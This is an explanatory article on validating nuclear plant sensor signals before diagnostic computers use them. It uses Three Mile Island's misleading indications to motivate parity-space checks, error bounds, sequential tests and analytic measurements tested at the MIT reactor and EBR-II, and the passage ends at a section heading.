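# Validating sensor signals before computers diagnose nuclear plant faults

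## Why did Three Mile Island make engineers distrust the inputs to diagnostic aids?

Signal validation means checking whether an instrument reading is believable before a computer displays it or uses it in a diagnosis. In nuclear power, the practice developed alongside diagnostic aids, computer systems that show operators what fault or accident the plant is probably undergoing. Both became more urgent after the accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, when operators misjudged the state of the reactor for more than two hours while its core lost cooling water. US plants then had to install a safety parameter display system (SPDS), a computer display of key safety variables, and some engineers built more ambitious aids to identify the accident in progress. Both the displays and the diagnostic aids depend on the signals they receive.

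Engineers usually check a reading by comparing it with something else. With direct redundancy, they compare two or more instruments that measure the same quantity, such as three level gauges on one tank. With analytic redundancy, they use a physical relationship to calculate the quantity from other measurements. For example, they can use the flows into and out of a tank to calculate how fast its level should change, then compare the result with the gauge. Three Mile Island is a hard test for both methods because the most damaging indications there did not come from broken instruments.

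### The plant and its instruments

Three Mile Island's Unit 2 was a pressurized water reactor. In this type of reactor, pumps drive water through the core, where it heats up, and then through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. High pressure keeps the reactor's own water liquid at temperatures far above its normal boiling point. If the pressure falls too low, the water reaches saturation, the point at which it boils, and steam begins to displace liquid. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the chain reaction stops, so the core still needs water after a shutdown.

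A tall tank called the pressurizer controls the pressure. It holds water below and steam above, and a pipe, the surge line, connects it to the hot water leaving the reactor. Electric heaters in the tank raise the pressure, and a cold spray lowers it. A pilot-operated relief valve at the top opens when the pressure climbs too high, and a separate block valve can close off the same line if the relief valve sticks open. In normal operation the rest of the circuit is full of liquid, so operators also use the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the whole system contains. At Three Mile Island they kept this level between 508 and 660 cm.

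That level reading passed through several steps on its way to the control room, which Anderson (1986), in *Analysis of TMI-2 Pressurizer Level Indications*, traced in a study for the US Department of Energy. Three transmitters, with connections spaced evenly around the tank, each compared the weight of the fluid inside it with the weight of a standing column of cooler water in an outside pipe, the reference leg. They sent a voltage to the control room, where a switch selected one of the three. An analog circuit corrected the selected signal for temperature and fed the panel gauge, a strip chart and the automatic level control. The plant computer made its own correction, with this formula:

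L = [(ρr − ρg) × D − ρc × DP] / (ρf − ρg)

Here L is the level, D is the 1,016 cm between the upper and lower connections, and DP is the measured pressure difference in centimeters of cold water. The densities are those of the water in the reference leg (ρr), the steam in the tank (ρg), cold water (ρc) and the liquid in the tank (ρf). The level reading was therefore a calculation that assumed, among other things, that the reference leg was full and at 125°F. Agreement between the panel gauge and the computer printout was weaker evidence than it looked, since both usually relied on the same transmitter.

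### The accident through its indications

Just after 4:00 a.m., the pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped. Within about eight seconds, the reactor water heated up and expanded, the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically, all as designed. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open, and its indicator light went out.

The plant added the light only after the valve had failed open during a shutdown in March 1978. Staff on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's special inquiry described its wiring in a draft on human factors, NRC (1979). The light came on when an electrical signal was sent to open the valve and went off when that signal ended. Its label referred to the valve's open and closed positions, but nothing in the circuit sensed the valve's position. The staff noted that this broke an existing military design standard, under which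 a display should reflect a change in the equipment and not merely the operation of a control.

About two minutes into the accident, falling pressure started the emergency injection pumps. Meanwhile, the pressurizer level was climbing, and by six minutes it had gone off the top of the scale. Operators had learned to read a high level as a full system and to avoid "going solid," or filling the pressurizer completely, which makes pressure hard to control. So they cut the injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. In *The Need For Change* (1979), the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed with earlier investigators that the accident would have stayed relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, though it put the deeper blame on training, procedures and the industry's attitudes.

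Other instruments showed evidence of the open relief valve. The valve discharged through a pipe into a drain tank, but the tank's gauges were behind the main control panel, about 50 feet from the operators, and kept no record of past values. An operator who checked them 10 to 15 minutes into the accident found the tank full. After the tank's safety disc burst, a supervisor read the tank as empty, but the needle had dropped below the bottom of the scale, which began at 60 inches. The crew correctly inferred that the disc had failed, but they blamed a safety valve that had been leaking for months and what they thought was a brief opening of the relief valve.

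The same leak made the temperature reading on the discharge pipe less useful. Before the accident the pipe had been running at about 180°F or slightly above, so a high reading no longer stood out. During the accident operators saw readings up to 285°F. They apparently expected a stuck valve to produce more than 500°F, but the pressure drop across the valve limited the temperature to nearer 300°F. After more than two hours, a supervisor arriving for the next shift noticed that the relief valve's pipe was about 25°F hotter than the safety valve's and correctly concluded that the relief valve was open. The crew then closed the block valve.

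Over 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, and the computer that logged them could print only one line every four seconds. The President's Commission found that the printer ran more than an hour late and jammed at one point. The NRC staff put the worst delay at over two hours, which at that rate implies a backlog of about 1,800 lines. Operators could bring the printout up to date only by erasing every alarm still waiting to print.

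The editor's introduction to Mike Derivan's *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* describes an earlier event that began almost exactly as the Three Mile Island accident did. Derivan was shift supervisor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on September 24, 1977, when a relief valve stuck open, pressure fell and the pressurizer level rose. According to the President's Commission, the operators interfered with emergency injection, apparently because they relied on the rising level. Nothing serious followed because the reactor was at only 9 percent power and the crew closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, warned in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. Neither the company nor the regulator passed clear instructions on to other plants.

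### Five kinds of bad indication

An instrument reading can mislead people because it is wrong, missing or late, because it correctly measures the wrong quantity, or because people misinterpret a correct one. Comparing similar instruments works well for detecting wrong readings but helps much less with the other problems.

None of the indications that misled the crew at Three Mile Island was clearly a wrong reading. The NRC described a better example of one at the Maine Yankee plant, where level instruments calibrated for cold water read higher than those calibrated for hot water. They should have read lower, because hot water is less dense and an instrument calibrated for it converts the same weight of water into a taller column. Anyone who compared the two sets could have seen that at least one was wrong. The NRC was discussing cold-calibrated instruments that share a reference leg. A fault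 in that leg can affect all of them together, so the useful comparison was with the hot-calibrated set.

The relief valve light correctly showed that the command to open had ended, but not whether the valve had closed. A second light on the same circuit would have gone out at the same moment, so a program comparing the two would have found nothing wrong. Other measurements, such as the temperature of the discharge pipe and the pressure in the drain tank, did contradict the light, but to use them a program needs to know how an open valve would affect each one. A program written to expect 500°F from a stuck valve would have repeated the crew's mistake, accepting the light because the pipe was only at 285°F. The NRC staff preferred to sense the valve's position directly. They conceded that the switches for this can also err, but thought a false "shut" unlikely.

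The most important missing reading was the water level in the reactor vessel. According to the NRC's public summary of the accident, designers saw no need for a gauge because the vessel was always full in normal operation. Without a gauge, there was no level reading to check against other signals. A calculation might have filled the gap by subtracting the water leaving the system from the water entering it, but nobody has reliable figures for the flows, and the NRC staff judged a definitive water balance impossible even afterward. New equipment was a more direct remedy, and Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, in *Instrument Accuracy in Reactor Vessel Inventory Tracking Systems*, trace the call for additional instruments to detect inadequate core cooling to studies of the accident. Readings beyond the end of a scale also count as missing, since a needle at its stop gives only a limit. Software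 can detect them with a simple test of whether a value lies at the edge of its range, which would have marked the drain tank's "empty" reading as unknown.

Late readings can pass a comparison because two values from an hour ago may agree with each other. Checking the time of each measurement against the present time exposes them. The NRC staff called the plant computer nearly useless for diagnosis during the accident, chiefly because unimportant alarms had swamped it. But they also thought that a properly programmed computer could help operators diagnose an emergency, which became the aim of diagnostic aids. An aid that drew its data from the alarm queue would have been diagnosing the plant as it was an hour or two earlier.

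### When the instrument is right

The pressurizer level is the hard case. A full pressurizer above a reactor that was running short of water looked so implausible that some investigators concluded the gauges must have failed. Anderson examined four proposed faults and rejected each as an explanation:

- Hydrogen bubbling out of the reference legs could have caused an error of at most 145 cm, and only if the pressure had collapsed instantly. It took 30 minutes to fall.
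- Boiling at the top of the reference legs would have shifted the reading by less than 25 cm, and only for a time.
- A pressure surge when operators restarted a pump at 174 minutes was far too gentle to break the lines. To reach the pressure at which the lines had been tested, water would have had to enter the pressurizer 2,000 times faster than it did.
- Heat in the basement was probably no worse than in a manufacturer's trial, which kept similar transmitters in steam above 230°F for 24 hours and found calibration errors below 5 percent.

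The operators had also compared the three transmitters themselves. At 43 minutes they asked the computer for all three outputs, and it printed 269, 279 and 257 cm. These figures are pressure differences, so a small number means a high level. The formula above, with the densities of boiling water and steam at the pressure of the time, converts 269 cm to a level of about 990 cm out of a possible 1,016. At 433 minutes they asked again, and the three outputs lay within 13 cm of one another. Agreement alone cannot exclude a fault that affects all three instruments equally, so Anderson relied on the physical calculations to exclude one. The study concluded that the level reading had been correct to within about 4 percent of its range.

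The pressurizer really was nearly full for much of the time that the core was losing water. Once the system reached saturation, steam displaced liquid in the reactor and its pipes, and the open valve drew fluid up into the pressurizer. The surge line dips before it rises, like the trap under a sink, and steam pushing up through it kept the water above from draining back. Anderson calculated that a pressure difference of 50 to 70 kilopascals, less than one atmosphere, was enough to keep the pressurizer full.

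Experiments support this account. Engineers simulated the accident ten times at Semiscale, a scaled-down model of a reactor system with a copy of the plant's surge line. The core became uncovered and overheated while the pressurizer stayed full of liquid. The engineers had to guess some of the injection flows, and the timing differed from the real event. A computer simulation also tracked the measured level closely for the first 100 minutes. It then predicted a drop of about 200 cm when operators shut off the last pumps, but the measured drop was 25 cm. Anderson attributed the mismatch to how the program modeled steam and water moving in opposite directions.

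Direct redundancy correctly confirmed the water level in the pressurizer. Three transmitters gave matching readings, and additional ones would have matched them too. The error was to infer the amount of water in the reactor from that level, and it was not limited to one crew. The NRC staff found the same misconception among operators, in the industry and in their own agency. A diagnostic aid designed in 1978 by the experts of the day could easily have contained the same rule. With that rule, it would have diagnosed too much water from a high level confirmed by three transmitters and a light that indicated a closed valve.

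The available pressure and temperature readings could have stopped the inference that a high pressurizer level meant a full system. That inference holds only while the water outside the pressurizer remains liquid, and the two readings together show whether it does. By Anderson's reconstruction, the water in the main pipes reached saturation about five minutes into the accident, well before the core was uncovered. From then on, a program that compared the two readings with the boiling point of water could have stopped using the level as evidence of how much water the system held, while still displaying it as a valid measurement of the level in the pressurizer.

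## How can redundant instruments show which one is wrong?

The three pressurizer level transmitters at Three Mile Island gave similar but not identical outputs. Healthy instruments rarely match exactly, so a program that compares them needs a rule for how far apart their readings can be. The parity-space method, which engineers developed for aircraft and later adapted to reactors, provides such a rule. It covers both detection (noticing that some reading is wrong) and isolation (identifying which one).

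### Checking readings in pairs

The method starts from a simple model of the readings, which Ray, Geiger and colleagues (1983), in *Analytic Redundancy for On-Line Fault Diagnosis in a Nuclear Reactor*, write as:

m = Hx + e

Here m is the list of readings, x is the true value and e is the list of errors. H describes how each reading depends on the true value. When all the instruments measure the same quantity in the same units, H is a column of ones, so each reading equals the true value plus that instrument's error. Each instrument has an error bound, b, which is the largest error engineers expect from it when it is working properly.

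Two healthy instruments differ most when one reads too high by its full bound and the other too low by its own. Readings i and j therefore agree if:

|mi − mj| ≤ bi + bj

If two instruments differ by more than the sum of their bounds, at least one has exceeded its bound. The program can establish this without the true value. The Three Mile Island outputs differed by at most 22 cm, so they would pass if each transmitter had a bound of 11 cm or more.

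The program compares every pair of readings, finds the largest set of readings that all agree with one another, and averages that set to estimate the true value. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n readings, so three instruments give three pairs and four give six.

Suppose, for illustration, that three instruments measure a reactor's pressure as 2,250, 2,246 and 2,190 pounds per square inch (psi). Each has an error bound of 15 psi, so two healthy readings can differ by up to 30 psi. The first two differ by 4 psi, so they agree. The third is 60 psi below the first and 56 psi below the second, so the program rejects it and averages the other two to get 2,248 psi. Including the bad reading would have lowered the average by 19 psi, to 2,229 psi.

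Without the second instrument, the program would have only the readings 2,250 and 2,190. It could detect a fault because they are too far apart, but it could not identify which one to reject. With the second instrument, it can identify the third as faulty, as long as only one of the three is. If the first were faulty, the second and third would agree, but they don't.

Three instruments don't always show which one is wrong. If they read 2,250, 2,225 and 2,200 psi, the middle reading is close enough to agree with both of the others, but the outer two are too far apart to agree, and either could be wrong. If no pair agrees, at least two of the three instruments have failed, and the program may have no usable estimate. A fourth instrument helps, because if two fail, two healthy ones remain. But two faulty instruments that agree with each other produce a tie, and a majority with the same error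 will outvote the healthy ones.

Because of such cases, Ray and colleagues graded each reading by how consistent it was with the others instead of passing or failing it. The NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (2006) describes later plant software from the Electric Power Research Institute, the US utilities' research organization, that gives a reading one point for every other reading it agrees with. The software then averages the readings, using the points as weights. Readings of 2,250, 2,225 and 2,200 psi get one, two and one points, so the estimate is 2,225 psi.

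Two US plants, Catawba and V.C. Summer, installed this program to monitor and troubleshoot their instruments. It gave good results overall but performed poorly where there were few instruments, as is common on the steam side of a plant. The French utility Électricité de France adopted a very similar averaging method at all 54 of its nuclear units.

### The parity vector

A pairwise check gives only a yes or a no. The parity vector, p, expresses the disagreement among the readings as a set of numbers with a size and a direction:

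p = Vm

Engineers choose the matrix V to meet two conditions. The first, VH = 0, removes the true value:

p = V(Hx + e) = VHx + Ve = Ve

Only the errors remain. The second condition is VV′ = I, where V′ is V with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix. The rows of V then have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so the calculation does not favor any instrument or magnify the noise.

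With three instruments, VH = 0 means that the numbers in each row of V add up to zero. One row can compare the first reading with the other two, in the proportions (2, −1, −1), and another can compare the second with the third, (0, 1, −1). These rows are already at right angles. Dividing the first by √6 and the second by √2 gives them length one, and produces the matrix that Ray and Phoha (2000), in *Calibration and estimation of redundant signals*, give for three sensors:

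- First row: (0.816, −0.408, −0.408)
- Second row: (0, 0.707, −0.707)

The three pressure readings then give:

- p1 = 0.816 × 2,250 − 0.408 × 2,246 − 0.408 × 2,190 ≈ 26.1
- p2 = 0.707 × 2,246 − 0.707 × 2,190 ≈ 39.6

If the true pressure and all three readings were 100 psi higher, the parity vector p would still be (26.1, 39.6). An identical error in all three instruments would also leave p unchanged, so we cannot detect it from p.

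An error in a single instrument moves p along a fixed line, called that instrument's failure direction, which is given by its column in V. On a graph of p1 against p2, a high reading from the first instrument moves p along the horizontal axis, at 0°. High readings from the second and third move it toward 120° and −120°. A low reading moves p the opposite way, so a low reading from the third instrument moves it toward 60°. In the example, p points to about 57°, which suggests that the third instrument is reading low.

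The vector also gives the size of the error. Its component along the 60° line is 47.4, and each psi of error in one instrument contributes 0.816, so the third instrument reads about 58 psi low, which is the gap between its reading of 2,190 and the estimate of 2,248. The component at right angles to that line is only 2.8, which is the 4 psi difference between the first two instruments divided by √2. The ambiguous readings of 2,250, 2,225 and 2,200 psi give a vector at exactly 30°, halfway between the directions for a high first instrument and a low third one.

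With two instruments, the parity vector is a single number, (m1 − m2)/√2. It is positive whether the first instrument reads too high or the second reads too low, so two instruments are enough to detect a fault but not to isolate it.

### From aircraft to reactors

For three gauges on one pressure, the pairwise check gives the same result as the parity vector with less arithmetic. The parity vector is more useful when no two instruments measure the same thing, which was the original problem in aircraft. In 1977, in a NATO volume on electronic flight control, J. E. Potter and M. C. Suman described a version for "skewed" instruments, which point in different directions. A gyroscope mounted at an angle senses a mixture of the aircraft's rotations about three axes. Two such gyroscopes can't be compared directly, but some combinations of several readings cancel out the true motion. Nasrallah and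 Graham's 1985 patent application, *System for determining DC drift and noise level using parity-space validation*, restated Potter and Suman's equations for use with reactor instruments.

Much of the early nuclear work came from the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts. In 1981, Draper and the reactor manufacturer Combustion Engineering published *On-line power plant signal validation technique utilizing parity-space representation and analytic redundancy*, a design for checking signals from a plant's steam generators and the pumps and pipes that feed them. That December, Mukund Desai and Asok Ray of Draper presented their general procedure for detecting and isolating faults at a control engineering conference in San Diego. According to their later summary in *A Fault Detection and Isolation Methodology Theory and Application* (1984), the procedure checks all the readings against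 one another at the same time. It uses the most consistent group to estimate the true value and the most inconsistent group to isolate faults.

Ray and colleagues tried the procedure on a 5-megawatt research reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had four measurements of power and four of coolant flow. During several months of tests, one flow sensor failed on its own. The program isolated it immediately and estimated the flow from the other three. This was the easiest case for the method because the failure was sudden and large, and three healthy sensors remained for comparison. Detecting small errors depends much more on the choice of error bounds.

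### Choosing the error bounds

Engineers can derive error bounds from the manufacturer's tolerances, such as those for calibration error, or from the scatter of readings during steady operation. At MIT, Ray and colleagues used both, along with the position of each sensor. For a reactor running at about 4.8 megawatts, their error bounds on the power measurements ranged from 0.05 to 0.25 megawatts, or roughly 1 to 5 percent of that power.

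One of those bounds changed during operation. A gamma-ray sensor was used to estimate the reactor's power from radioactive nitrogen in the water leaving the core. The water took some time to reach the sensor, so even a healthy sensor's reading would briefly differ from the others when the power changed. The program widened the sensor's bound according to how fast the coolant temperature was changing. There were practically no false alarms during the tests.

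Wide bounds let more faults go undetected. In the pressure example, an instrument that reads 30 psi low still agrees with one that is exactly right, and one that reads 45 psi low agrees with a working instrument that reads 15 psi low. An accepted reading can therefore be wrong by more than the 15 psi bound. An instrument stuck at one value also passes as long as the pressure stays close to that value.

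Narrow bounds cause false alarms. The false alarm rates below assume that the program checks three healthy instruments once a second and that their random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 psi.

| Error bound on each instrument | Largest difference that passes | False alarms from three healthy instruments |
|---|---|---|
| 10 psi | 20 psi | About 1,100 a day |
| 15 psi | 30 psi | About six a day |
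| 20 psi | 40 psi | About one in eight months |

Which row is best depends on how the signal is used. Operators would soon ignore a display that raised six false alarms a day, but a 40 psi disagreement may be too large for a signal that feeds an automatic control.

### Using more than one sample

Checking several samples before raising an alarm makes this choice easier. In one procedure that Nasrallah and Graham describe, a sensor counts as failed only after, for example, three inconsistent readings in a row. With the 10 psi bounds in the table, three checks in a row would fail by chance only about once in five days. This procedure would raise far fewer false alarms than a single check with 15 psi bounds and could detect smaller errors, but it would take two seconds longer.

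This calculation assumes that the noise in one sample is independent of the noise in the next. In a plant, some noise comes from the process itself, such as boiling that disturbs the water level in a steam generator. If a disturbance outlasts the interval between samples, false alarms will come in runs and the benefit will be smaller.

The sequential probability ratio test uses more of the information in past readings than a count of failed checks does, because it adds up the evidence from every sample. For each sample, the program takes the residual, which is the difference between the reading and the value expected from other information. It calculates how probable that residual would be if the instrument had a particular fault, divides this by how probable it would be if the instrument were healthy, and adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running total. The program reports a fault if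 the total rises to an upper limit, and accepts the instrument as healthy and starts again if the total falls to a lower one.

The limits depend on the error rates that engineers are willing to accept. For a false-alarm probability α and a missed-fault probability β, they are approximately:

- Upper limit: ln[(1 − β)/α]
- Lower limit: ln[β/(1 − α)]

With α at 1 in 10,000 and β at 1 in 100, the upper limit is about 9.2. If the program tests for a constant error equal to one standard deviation of the noise, and the instrument has that error, each sample adds 0.5 to the total on average. The program therefore needs about 18 samples to detect the error, which could not be distinguished from noise in a single reading.

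Gross and Humenik (1991) designed and tested an algorithm of this kind for signals from identical sensors in an operating reactor. *An expert system for testing industrial processes and determining sensor status*, a later patent, describes the test as widely used for signal validation in the nuclear industry. The test's weakness is that its probabilities depend on an estimate of the noise. If engineers underestimate the noise, the total will climb too quickly and the actual false-alarm rate will exceed the one they chose.

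### Separating drift from noise

An instrument whose calibration drifts slowly can spend weeks inside its error bound while its readings get steadily worse. Nasrallah and Graham look for drift by keeping a running average of the parity vector:

new average = (1 − W) × old average + W × latest parity vector

A suggested weight, W, of 0.01 or 0.02 makes the average cover roughly the last 100 or 50 samples. Random noise pushes the vector in all directions and mostly averages out, while drift keeps pushing it the same way. The average therefore measures the drift, and subtracting it from the latest vector leaves the noise. Maintenance staff can use the result to recalibrate an instrument before it fails a check.

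To divide the drift among the instruments, the procedure makes a further assumption, that the instrument reading closest to the mean of all three is correct. If the long-run average parity vector were (26.1, 39.6), as in the pressure example, the procedure would treat the second instrument as correct and report that the first reads 4 psi high and the third 56 psi low. The same vector would result if the first instrument were correct, the second read 4 psi low and the third read 60 psi low. The readings alone are not enough to determine which description is right, because the parity vector contains only differences between them.

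Ray and Phoha dealt with drift by gradually reducing a suspect sensor's influence on the estimate. Their program updates the probability that each sensor has failed, using a calculation similar to the sequential test, and lowers the sensor's weight as that probability rises. They assumed a one-in-a-million chance of failure per minute, because similar sensors at the plant lasted about 700 days on average, or roughly a million minutes. The weight never falls below a thousandth of its normal value, so a sensor can regain its influence after a repair.

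They tested the program on 100 hours of data from four steam temperature sensors at a coal-fired power plant. From 12.5 to 75 hours, they added an artificial drift of about 1.2°F per hour to one sensor. A plain average of the four drifted at a quarter of that rate, or about 18°F by the end. The weighted estimate stayed close to the three healthy sensors. Because the program was designed to react slowly to small fluctuations, it did not reduce the drifting sensor's weight much until about 32 hours, when that sensor was already about 23°F off.

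In the same test, the program also temporarily reduced the weights of two healthy sensors, because a swing in steam temperature at around 65 hours reached the sensors at different times. Ray and Phoha then ran the program at the plant for six months. No sensor failed in that time, so their evidence about faults comes from the artificial drift.

### Error bounds or noise statistics?

The main alternative in the early 1980s was filters that assume the noise statistics are known. A Kalman filter, the best-known example, uses a mathematical model to predict the next readings and then corrects its prediction when they arrive. The size of the correction depends on how much random variation engineers have specified for the plant and each instrument. Residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted readings, suggest a fault if they are too large or stay on one side of zero.

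Ray and colleagues preferred error bounds because engineers can usually get them from the manufacturer, whereas noise statistics require detailed study. The bounds also hold whether or not the noise follows a bell curve. The pairwise checks need no multiplication, which mattered on the small computers of the time. Filters, by contrast, had to solve several differential equations and were more vulnerable to errors in the plant model. Measurements at the MIT reactor also showed that the variations in different sensors were correlated, possibly because all of them were picking up real fluctuations in the plant. A filter designer would have to describe those correlations too.

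Noise statistics have an important advantage, which is that engineers can calculate how often a check will go wrong. Gustafsson (2005), in *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*, rescales the parity vector so that the noise has a standard deviation of one in every direction. If the noise follows a bell curve and the vector has two components, the probability that noise alone makes it longer than a threshold h is:

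P = e^(−h²/2)

For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, h is about 4.3. In the pressure example, with a standard deviation of 5 psi, that corresponds to a length of 21.5, and the actual vector has a length of 47.4. An error bound from a specification sheet gives neither the false-alarm rate nor the probability of blaming the wrong fault, which Gustafsson also derives. The probability of blaming the wrong fault rises when two failure directions are close together and falls as the fault gets larger.

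The same work shows that the two approaches are more alike than the early debate suggests. The residuals from a Kalman filter can be converted into a parity vector, and Gustafsson treats the two designs as more or less equivalent. Accounting for noise matters more than the choice between them. In a simulated electric motor, a parity check that ignored noise worked perfectly on clean signals but became very erratic after Gustafsson added a small amount of measurement noise.

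An engineer who has only a specification sheet can start with error bounds, while good records of an instrument's noise can be used to set false-alarm rates. Ray and Phoha used both approaches, rejecting large, sudden errors with bounds and handling slow drift with a filter that took the parity vector as its input. If there are only two instruments, a filter that includes a model of the plant can also help, because its prediction can serve as the third value needed to identify the faulty one.

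## How can a calculation stand in for a missing sensor, and did it work?

The MIT research reactor had only two measurements of the temperature difference between the water leaving the core and the water returning to it, too few to show which was wrong if they disagreed. Ray and colleagues therefore calculated this difference from the power and the coolant flow, and used the result as a third measurement. Engineers call such a calculated value an analytic measurement.

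Another sensor would have done the same job as the calculation, but cost, lack of space and radiation often prevent plants from adding one. In the early 1980s, pressurized water reactors often lacked a third sensor for feedwater flow into the steam generators or steam flow out of them.

### Calculating the temperature difference

In steady operation, if no heat escapes elsewhere, the coolant carries away all the heat that the reactor produces. The temperature difference is then:

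ΔT = Q / (F × C)

Here Q is the power, F is the mass of coolant flowing per second and C is the heat needed to warm one kilogram of water by one degree, 4,175 joules. At full load, the four power measurements at MIT averaged 4.827 megawatts (MW) and the four flow measurements averaged 143.0 kilograms per second, which gives:

ΔT = 4,827,000 / (143.0 × 4,175) ≈ 8.1°C

The formula's result is within about 0.3°C of the two direct measurements, which averaged 7.81 and 7.73°C. If one sensor failed and read 9.5°C, the other sensor and the calculation would still roughly agree, so the program could reject the 9.5°C reading.

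The calculated value is too high partly because some heat leaves by other routes, escaping to the air through the graphite and concrete shield around the core and passing through the reflector, a layer of heavy water that returns stray neutrons to the fuel. The coefficients that Ray and colleagues list imply a loss of about 0.1 MW once the shield has warmed up, which accounts for roughly half of the gap. The rest is small enough to be sensor error.

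A gap of 0.3°C matters because the error bounds on the temperature measurements were only 0.3 to 0.5°C. A calculation that was always 0.3°C too high would use up much of that margin even when nothing was wrong.

### Following changes in power

The simple formula is much less accurate when the power changes. If the power rose by 15 percent, the calculated temperature difference would jump by 1.2°C, but the sensors would respond more slowly because the water has to warm up and then travel to them. The program would raise a false alarm, since even the widest error bounds allow two measurements to differ by only 1.0°C.

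Ray and colleagues avoided this by keeping track of the heat stored in each part of the system. In simplified form, their equation for the tank that holds the core is:

M × dT/dt = 0.988Q − F × C × (Th − Tc) − losses

M is the heat needed to warm the contents of the tank by one degree, about 3.5 million joules, and dT/dt is the rate at which their average temperature, T, rises. Th and Tc are the temperatures of the water leaving and entering the tank. The factor of 0.988 allows for the 1.2 percent of the power that goes straight into the reflector as radiation. By this equation, an extra 0.5 MW would at first warm the tank by about 0.14°C per second, and the warming would slow as the outgoing water carried more heat away.

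Similar equations cover the reflector, the shield and the heat exchangers, which pass heat to a secondary coolant. Warming the shield by one degree takes about 100 times as much heat as warming the core tank by one degree. The shield cooled every weekend, when the reactor was off, and warmed again during the week, so the heat loss changed from day to day even at constant power.

The temperature sensors were next to the heat exchangers, some distance from the core. To allow for the water's travel time, the model makes the temperature at each pipe's outlet move gradually toward the temperature at its inlet. After a sudden change, the outlet temperature covers about 63 percent of the gap in 21 seconds on the hot side and 17 seconds on the cold side. In a real pipe, the change arrives later and more abruptly, so the approximation is worst just after a change. When Ray and colleagues made large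 changes in power, the calculated and measured temperature differences diverged slightly at first and then agreed closely.

The program checked the model's measured inputs, power and flow, before using them. If one of the four power sensors read 1 MW too high and the program averaged it with the others, the average would rise by 0.25 MW and the calculated temperature difference by 0.4°C, enough to cast doubt on two healthy temperature sensors. Checking the power removes the bad sensor before it can affect the model.

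The computer had no readings of the secondary coolant or the outside air, so the model had to assume their temperatures. Neither temperature matters much in steady operation. Based on the model's coefficients, if the secondary coolant were 10°C warmer than assumed, the calculated difference would change by only about 0.04°C.

The fuel in the MIT reactor was less than 8°C hotter than the water around it, so the model could treat the two as a single body. Ray and colleagues noted that fuel in a commercial reactor is much hotter than its coolant, so a model of one would need extra equations for the fuel's temperature and the heat flowing out of it.

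### Faults in a running reactor

The whole program needed about 20 kilobytes of memory and less than 130 milliseconds per cycle on a minicomputer. It checked the signals between one and five times a second. Isolators on the most important signals prevented a fault in the computer from affecting the reactor.

The program raised almost no false alarms over several months, which is good evidence that the model was accurate enough for this reactor. The program did not need the model to isolate the flow sensor that failed in that time. The evidence that the calculation could help identify a bad sensor therefore comes from faults that Ray and colleagues introduced with permission from the reactor's safety committee.

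| What the engineers did | What the program did |
|---|---|
| Changed the calibration of one temperature-difference sensor until its error modestly exceeded its bound | Isolated the sensor as reading too high within a few samples |
| Made individual readings drift | Raised an alarm after the drift passed the error bound, usually sooner for faster drifts |
| Added random noise to several readings | Raised more alarms as the noise increased |
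| Disconnected sensors one at a time | Isolated each one immediately |

The calibration test shows most directly how a calculation can stand in for a missing sensor. One temperature sensor agreed with the calculation and the other did not. The two sensors alone could not have shown which one was wrong. But the engineers deliberately used faults larger than the error bounds, so the tests show little about smaller ones.

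Another test changed the plant by opening a port that let radiation out through the reactor's reflector for experiments. This altered the pattern of neutrons around the core, so one neutron detector was no longer calibrated correctly for measuring total power. The program raised an alarm and estimated the power from the other sensors.

The program was right to stop using that detector to estimate power, but a technician sent to repair it would have found nothing broken. Ray and colleagues suggested that the alarm could warn operators that someone had opened the port by accident. That works only if the operators know that an open port has this effect. The program already corrected the detectors' readings for a similar effect from moving the control blades, because the engineers had measured that effect in advance and the computer received the blades' position.

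### Calculating flow with the pumps off

Another test used the Experimental Breeder Reactor-II (EBR-II), a reactor in Idaho cooled by liquid sodium. After a shutdown, sodium can keep circulating without the main pumps because hot sodium is lighter than cold and rises. Witt and Meyer (1986), in *Demonstration of Methods for Analytic Measurement of Natural Circulation Flow in EBR-II*, calculated this flow, which was only a few percent of normal, for five shutdown tests and compared it with flowmeter readings.

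Two of their three calculations rearranged the heat balance to find the flow:

F = (decay heat + stored heat released) / (C × temperature rise)

The program calculated decay heat, which the fuel keeps producing after shutdown, from the reactor's recent power history. The two calculations used different thermocouples (temperature sensors) for the sodium leaving the core.

The remaining calculation compared the temperature rise in different fuel assemblies, the bundles that make up the core, and did not require a value for the power. At high flow, some assemblies heat the sodium much more than others. As the flow falls, buoyancy draws proportionally more sodium through the hot assemblies, and the temperature rises in the different assemblies become more alike. Witt and Meyer calculated the ratios between these temperature rises for a range of flows and stored them in tables, so that the computer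 could look up the flow during a test.

They found that power had little effect on these ratios, because heat passed easily between neighboring assemblies. At 5.6 percent of full flow, the temperature rise in the central assembly was 76 percent of the average at 5 percent of normal power, and 74 percent at 1 percent of normal power.

The calculated flows generally agreed with the flowmeters, but both heat balances consistently overestimated the flow in one test and performed poorly in another. Witt and Meyer traced much of this to the temperature readings. Some of the outlet thermocouples were in a relatively cool part of the vessel, and another measured the sodium after it had lost heat to its surroundings. Their low readings made the temperature rise look too small and therefore the flow too large. In one test, the inlet thermocouple read about 700°F when the sodium was supposed to be at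 680°F, which Witt and Meyer estimated could make the calculated flow 20 percent too high.

The same temperature error changes the calculated flow more when the temperature rise is small. An error of 5°F changes the flow by about 5 percent if the sodium warms by 100°F, but by roughly 25 percent if it warms by 20°F. An error bound on an analytic measurement therefore has to change with the state of the plant. The assembly comparison assumed that conditions changed slowly, and it performed poorly in the first minute after a shutdown.

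Witt and Meyer also combined the three calculations with the flowmeter reading, and reported that the result was consistently close to the flowmeter reading. They would have agreed to some extent anyway, because the flowmeter reading made up a third of the combined value. If all three calculations were 30 percent too high, the combined value would be only 20 percent too high. The calculations were also not independent, because they all used the same inlet thermocouple. A fault in it could make them agree on a wrong value and outweigh a correct flowmeter reading.

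### Small models for a large plant

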